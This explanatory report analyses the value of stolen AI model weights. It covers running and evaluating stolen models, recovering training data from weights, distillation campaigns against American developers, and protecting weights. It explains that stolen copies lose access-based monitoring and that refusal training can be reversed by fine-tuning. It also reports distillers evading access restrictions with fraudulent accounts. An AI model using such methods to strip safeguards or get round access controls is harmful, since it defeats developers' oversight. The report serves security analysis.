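The computing hardware a thief needs depends on the purpose of the theft. An intelligence service that wants a better model for a few dozen analysts could manage with two or three machines, each drawing 10 to 15 kilowatts. A government that wants to offer the model to millions of people, or run thousands of copies to write software or hack into computers, needs a data centre with several megawatts of power.

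### Software and instructions

The thief also needs inference software, which carries out the model's calculations in the right order. Open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this for many models. They work best when a new model resembles an old one, but the model K3 was different. Most of its layers keep a running summary of the text and overwrite it at every token, while the rest store an entry for every token. SGLang's developers had to rebuild much of their memory management to handle both.

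Mistakes in this software can be hard to notice. In one early version, according to LMSYS, the engineers recalculated a value with a slightly different formula. Every answer looked correct, but the running summary was drifting from its correct value. The corrected version matches the standard method, which uses more memory, bit for bit. A thief who made a similar mistake might conclude that the stolen model was less capable than it was.

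If the owner also sells access to the model, a thief can check the stolen copy by sending the same questions to it and the original and comparing the answers, much as someone copying hardware tests the original and the copy on the same bench. The thief cannot make this comparison if the owner has never released the model.

The software needs some information that is not in the weights. SemiAnalysis lists settings from a small file that accompanies K3, including the type of each of its 93 layers and two constants in a formula used throughout the model. Someone with only the weights could infer many of the settings from how the numbers are arranged, but would have to find the constants by trial and error. Each trial would be quick, so this would probably only delay a good team.

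Input to K3 must also follow a particular format. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that a program has to assemble each request with exact markers that separate the user's words from instructions and tool results. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the operator must also return the model's earlier reasoning to it in a long conversation. Moonshot publishes these requirements, but a thief who did not have them might run the model for weeks without knowing that it could perform better.

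### How soon outsiders ran K3 and K3.1 Pro

Open-weight releases show what people can do with a model they did not train. Moonshot began offering K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. vLLM and SGLang could both run it that day, as could Umans, which worked from the public download without an advance briefing from Moonshot.

On 28 July Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that is not on the official list of suitable hardware. The model was ready for requests eleven minutes after the software started, and the 32 chips together cost $64 an hour. Hyperstack and Umans both sell computing services, so they have a reason to make the work look easy. But Umans also reports which setups failed, and vLLM's own account confirms that the software was ready on the first day.

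The first working version is usually slow. SGLang's engineers started at 44 tokens a second for a single user and reached 112 after fifteen rounds of improvements. People who copy hardware also get one example working long before they can produce it efficiently, but that second stage takes a factory years, while here it took a software team weeks or months.

Outsiders could adapt the model almost as quickly. With 12 hours of further training, the LMSYS team raised K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is surprisingly low for such a strong model, probably because of how the team set up the test. The result is therefore good evidence that outsiders could change K3, but not that they had made it better at mathematics than Moonshot had.

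Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, on 4 November. By the next day, Huawei had announced software to run the model on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, included ready-made commands for starting the model. This was an easier test than K3 because engineers had spent the summer learning to run K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with more training at the end.

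These releases make a stolen model look easier to use than it would be, because the developer wanted outsiders to be able to run its model. When Moonshot AI announced K3, it was already working with companies that would run the model and with maintainers of open-source software, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. On 22 July, five days before the public could download the model, vLLM (2026) reported that it was finishing the integration with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD. Umans had no such arrangement, but it used the resulting software.

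A thief would have to do this work in secret and without the developer's help. A competent team might need a few weeks if it also had the developer's inference code, or a few months if it had only the weights of a model as unusual as K3. Both are guesses, but even a few months is far less than the five years the Soviet Union needed to go from capturing a B-29 to operating copies in quantity.

### Testing a rival's model

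Governments already study foreign models the way air forces once studied captured fighters. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on rented H200 and B200 chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced a result DeepSeek had published to check its setup.

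The evaluators then gave the model tests in hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. They combined the results with a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

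By this measure, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The estimates differ partly because a developer chooses which tests to publish. CAISI also used tests that no developer could have seen, such as one in which the model rewrites a program in another language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on it, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI committed itself to its list of tests before it saw the results, which reduces the risk that, as an American agency, it favoured tests on which American models do well.

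Because the evaluators had the weights, they could do this on computers they chose, without sending secret questions to DeepSeek. They had less freedom with K3, which they tested before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate was uncertain.

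Even so, K3 did clearly worse in the tests than the best American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. But K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. That network had no defenders, so a real company's would probably have been harder to break into.

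None of this required knowing how Moonshot or DeepSeek had trained their models. A state that stole an unreleased model could test it the same way and learn what its rival would soon be able to do. That knowledge alone might make the theft worthwhile.

### What happens to the safeguards

Developers protect a model partly by controlling access to it. They can watch for misuse, block certain requests and ban users. These protections run on the developers' computers, so a stolen model file does not include them.

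Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, so a stolen copy keeps this protection, but fine-tuning can weaken it. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse such training easily. Its evaluators did not need to do so with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused only a few hacking tasks and complied when they asked again.

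A developer that plans to publish a model can try to remove dangerous abilities first. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. A developer whose model is stolen has no chance to do this, and the stolen copy may be a version that the developer had judged too dangerous to release or had not finished testing.

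### Whether scarce chips would stop a thief

A thief can run a few copies of a stolen model without many chips or the best ones. Hyperstack needed only 32 chips of an older type, and a state that trains its own models has many times that number. American export controls restrict the sale of the best AI chips to China, and some people argue that a stolen model is of little use without those chips. They have a good argument about serving a large population, which takes thousands of chips.

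Huawei's support for K3.1 Pro suggests that a Chinese thief could also run a stolen model on domestic chips. Huawei's announcement does not show how fast K3.1 Pro runs on its chips or how many chips it can supply. But a slow model may be enough for an intelligence service that can leave it running overnight.

A shortage of chips limits how much a stolen model adds. A state that already runs K3.1 Pro on all its available chips would have to reassign some of them to run the stolen model. It would get better answers from those chips, but not more of them, and probably fewer if the stolen model were larger.

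### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model loses most of its advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 across all subjects. A thief might therefore gain a lead of about half a year over people who waited for a free model.

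A stolen model's lead may be short, but the thief can start using the model almost at once, whereas the Tu-4 was close to obsolete by the time the Soviet air force had it in quantity. If the model is eight months ahead and takes one month to get running, the thief has seven months of the lead left. If getting the software to work takes four months, half the lead is gone.

The lead could also be longer than these averages. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Three months later, K3 did not take full control in any of the Chrome tasks, which suggests that open models may take a while to match it. Even a lead of a few months may be enough for a hacker, because access to a network can last long after the model that helped to obtain it is out of date.

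A stolen model's lead over free ones matters less for ordinary work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the model of that name fourth among 215 in October 2026, shortly before Moonshot gave it away. A company that wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to risk using a stolen model.

### Whether the thief would miss the developer's tools

AI models increasingly work as agents, which use other programs to search the web, edit files and run code. The developer writes the software that connects a model to these tools, and a thief who steals the model's weights may not get that software. If the model depended heavily on it, the weights alone would be worth much less.

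Moonshot's results for K3 suggest that the dependence can be small. On one software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3% with a simple outside program. On Moonshot's internal coding test, it scored 72.9% with the company's software and 73.7% with Claude Code, from its American competitor Anthropic. Both differences are less than one percentage point and are probably noise.

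Both tests involve coding, for which good agent software is widely available. A company that never publishes its weights might also tailor a model more closely to its private tools than Moonshot does, and a thief without those tools would then lose more. But agent software is ordinary code that a skilled programmer can write, perhaps with the stolen model's help. It is much easier to replace than the B-29's radar or a mirror from an ASML machine.

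### Protecting the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an influential early study of the protection developers need, described 38 kinds of attack and proposed five levels of security, each intended to stop a more capable class of attacker. The highest was meant to withstand the best-equipped states, and RAND judged that developers could not yet achieve it. The report's recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

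Anthropic announced stronger security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The measures included two-person approval for some kinds of access and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop a state that had made the company a priority target.

Limiting outgoing data slows a thief down because the model file is so large. At one megabit a second, the one-terabyte model would take 93 days to move instead of 22 hours, which gives the owner far more time to notice. Such a limit need not interfere with customers, because text takes up very little space. Umans' pair of machines wrote at most 1,163 tokens a second, which is only about 40 kilobits a second at four or five characters to a token.

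In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. A licence requirement can stop a company from sending its weights to a data centre in a country the government objects to, but it does little against a thief, who would ignore it.

The theft of weights is also harder to notice and respond to than the loss of hardware. The Soviet Union knew that it had lost a MiG-25 and could change the radar in the others. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it may not discover the theft for months, if at all. Once it does, it can warn people and help them fix the flaws that the model is good at finding, but it cannot recall the stolen copy or switch it off.

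## What a model's weights do not reveal about training

A model's weights are a nearly complete record of the finished product, so a thief can run a stolen model until free ones catch up with it. After that, keeping pace with the developer means training a new model. This takes knowledge that the weights record poorly, including which data the developer chose, in what order it used them, which methods failed, and how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months.

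According to a reply in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, engineers can infer much of a model's architecture from the weight file, which lists every block of numbers with its size and probably an informative name. A separate file contains the vocabulary, the list of tokens into which the model divides text. If the developer's advantage was a new kind of layer, someone who steals the weights gets that too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting training methods, accept that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

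### Working back to the data

The vocabulary also gives some evidence about the training data. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a method that estimates how much of each kind of text the developer used to build the vocabulary. The method needs only the vocabulary and a few samples of each likely kind of text. But a developer may build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A second method in the survey estimates the training mixture from text the model generates, but it depends on assumptions about how the mixture affects performance.

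Other researchers have worked from the weights themselves. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find data that would do the same job as a model's hidden fine-tuning data. They assumed that the copier has both the base model, with weights θ₀, and the fine-tuned one, with weights θ₁. The difference between them shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. For any passage x, a computer can also calculate g(x), the change that training on x would make to the base model. The method adds passages one at a time to make this sum as large as possible:

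Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

In other words, it looks for passages that would together have pushed the model the way it actually went.

In one set of tests, a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights had been fine-tuned on hidden data, 10,000 labelled examples for classifying text. The researchers had this model label 10,000 Wikipedia passages, selected 1,000 of them, and trained a new model on those. The table gives the new model's accuracy.

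| Task | Blind guessing | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 25% | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Factual articles, 14 topics | 7% | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, 2 verdicts | 50% | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data. In another test, on Llama models with one billion and three billion weights, they closed more than three-quarters of the gap.

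However, the selected passages were hardly more like the hidden data than random ones were. On the news task, the distance from the hidden data was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for the selected ones. In a separate check, a selection entirely of real examples scored about 0.69. The method had found a substitute that worked, much as a foundry may find a heat treatment that works without learning which one the original maker used. The method did better when Morris and colleagues mixed some of the real examples into the pool, so a developer that fine-tunes on public text is more vulnerable to it.

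In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data rather than the text itself. They blended a base model and its fine-tuned version in 15 steps to imitate the missing stages of training. At each step they measured how strongly samples of each kind of text pulled the model towards the final weights. On average, their best estimate of each share was off by 4.6 percentage points for BERT, a small model, and 10.4 points for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4 points. For GPT-2, a kind of text that made up 30% of the data might come out as 20% or 40%. The researchers also knew which kinds of text to look for and could draw samples from the same source, advantages a thief often would not have.

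Both methods need the base model, so a thief might have to steal that too, and would still learn nothing about how the developer had trained it. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) comes closer to addressing that problem. The researchers trained 300 small models, 100 at each of three sizes, on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. The weights varied with the mixture so consistently that a program could learn to generate working weights for mixtures it had not seen.

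The mixture evidently affects the whole model. But learning to infer it from the weights this way takes a large collection of similar models with known mixtures, and the largest models in the zoo had 355 million weights. Moonshot's K3 has nearly 8,000 times as many, and anyone who could afford to train a hundred models of that size would have little need to steal one.

### Failed runs and broken chips

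None of these methods recovers the order in which a developer used its data or the tasks it set in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A thief can test the model's skills and guess what sort of tasks produced them, but quite different sets of tasks could produce much the same skill.

The weights also come from the run that worked, and they don't record the attempts before it. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for its V3 model's final training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and they cite an outside estimate of about $1.6 billion for the company's servers. Those servers also did other work, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of the failures, but the final run was clearly a small part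 of what DeepSeek had to pay for before it could make the model.

The engineering that keeps a large run going is just as hard to see in the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, and each chip fails once in five years on average. Some chip will fail about every four and a half hours. If each failure stops training for an hour, the run loses roughly a fifth of its time, so engineers write software that regularly saves the model's state and restarts the run quickly. The finished weights look the same however well that software worked.

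A thief could also ask the model how its developer trained it. Models can repeat passages from their training data, but this would expose the developer's methods only if that data included the developer's internal documents.

### Using the model as a teacher

Unlike a captured bomber, which could show engineers what to build but could not help build it, a model can do part of the work of making another model by producing training material. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

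The copier writes or collects many questions in the areas where its own model is weak. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and records the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It then throws out bad answers, for example by running any code to see whether it works, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. Finally, it tests the student, finds where it is still weak, and writes more questions.

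A thief who has the weights can do this better than a customer who buys answers. At every step, a model gives each possible next token a probability, but a customer usually sees only the token it picks. If the teacher gives "high" 60% and "normal" 30%, the customer sees just one of those words, while the thief can read both figures. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), the thief can train the student to reduce

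−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so each token teaches the student more than a single word would.

The teacher model can also make up for some of the missing reinforcement-learning tasks by generating new ones or grading the student's attempts. But distillation reproduces the teacher's behaviour without showing how the teacher acquired it, much as the Soviet ES engineers reproduced IBM's instruction set with their own circuits.

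### The accusations of 2026

American developers say that Chinese competitors have been distilling their models for years, without stealing any weights. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, account data and, for Moonshot, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Most of the questions concerned programming and using software tools. DeepSeek had also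 asked Claude to grade answers and to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. None of the three had replied publicly when the trade publication TechInformed ran *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted a Chinese industry researcher, Tian Feng, who called the charges an attempt to kick away the ladder. In July American officials made similar accusations about Moonshot's K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled the model, and that some pointed to its technical innovations.

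In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) formally accused six firms of distilling American models and called distillation the core of their strategy. It said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also defended distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

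Later that month, OpenAI described a campaign against its reasoning models that had bypassed its encryption in a new way. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

The accusers have probably shown that large-scale distillation took place, since several companies report similar patterns and the ministry defended the practice, but the details are less certain. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong.

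### How much distillation gives

The U.S. agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they give no figures. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI depends on it. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends on distillation "in significant part", but that claim also supports its case for tighter chip controls.

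If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the company collected 26 billion tokens through distillation. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so this could not have replaced the main part of training. But it is a lot for fine-tuning, which often uses between thousands and millions of examples, according to Morris and colleagues. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have made a difference there. Moonshot could not have got the unusual layers in K3 from outputs, since text doesn't show which layers produced it.

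When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Both companies evidently thought that distillation helped, although neither decision shows by how much.

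The agencies say that Z.ai, another of the accused companies, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). One would expect such rapid progress if distillation works well, but Z.ai was also doing its own research, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

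MiniMax's quick switch also suggests that distillers need not fall as far behind as the ES engineers, who started on each new IBM design about two years late. But distillers depend on access to the developer's model. The American agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, to degrade the copier's training data, but a developer can't alter the answers from a stolen copy of the weights.

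### Help with the next model

A stolen model can also write and debug the software for training its successor. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine code for its own software. That shows an AI developer using a rival's model in its daily work, but not how much time the model saved.

The saving depends on how much of the work is programming. If programming takes up a fraction f of a project and the model makes it s times faster, the project takes

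(1 − f) + f/s

of its original time. Suppose programming is 40% of the work. A model that makes it five times faster cuts the project to 68% of its original length. The rest of the time goes on such things as waiting for training runs to finish, which better code shortens only a little.

A thief's gain is smaller than that, because anyone can download a good model. If a free model makes programming three times faster, the project takes 73% of its original time, and the stolen model shortens it by only about another 7%. The gain would be much larger if the stolen model could also choose the experiments and interpret the results, since a laboratory short of chips wastes much of its time on experiments that had no chance of working.

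### Weights or training secrets

Developers must decide whether to put more effort into protecting their weights or their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some methods are worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them in every model they train afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained.

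Better methods also reduce the number of chips a laboratory needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. If that rate still holds, a laboratory whose methods are a year out of date could steal current ones and then do with 10,000 chips what used to take almost 30,000. A stolen model, by comparison, may lose its lead over free ones in about half a year. Methods are also harder to guard, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and some are short enough to disclose in a casual conversation.

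Stolen weights, however, work at once, even for a thief with few chips and no researchers. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights*, a legal commentary, describes the weights as the largest single investment in building a model and the source code as often unremarkable. A training recipe that takes a year to use won't help a state that wants to break into an enemy's networks this month. The stolen model can also teach and write code, so it gives the thief some help with building the next model.

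Training secrets also go out of date. If methods improve threefold each year, a thief who learns nothing new for six months falls behind by a factor of about 1.7. A description of a method seldom includes everything that made it work. Khariton had a detailed diagram of the American bomb, but his team still repeated the calculations. An AI laboratory can check a stolen method on a small model much faster than Khariton's team could check the bomb design, but the laboratory may need months to find out whether the method works on a large one.

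Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to measure what either kind of theft is worth. Of the 20 experts they consulted, one specialised in AI research, one in AI safety, and nearly all the others worked in security. Such a group is better placed to judge how a secret might leak than how much a rival laboratory would gain from it.

Whether a thief would gain more from a model's weights or from the methods used to train it probably depends on the thief's ability to use those methods. A state with large data centres and experienced laboratories would gain more from the methods, since it could apply them to model after model. A state or criminal group without those resources could use only the weights. Developers that worry about China should therefore guard their methods at least as carefully as their weights.

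A controlled comparison would be better evidence than any of these arguments. Two equally good teams would get the same chips. One team would also get the weights of a strong model, and the other would get a full account of how that model was trained. A judge would compare what each team could do after a month, then compare the new models they had trained after a year. Nobody is likely to pay for this at full scale, but a university could try it with a small model whose developer has published everything.

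Researchers could also test whether the methods for recovering training data work on large models by trying them on one whose training data are already public. If they could reconstruct most of the training recipe from the weights alone, a developer that lost its weights would also lose many of its training secrets.
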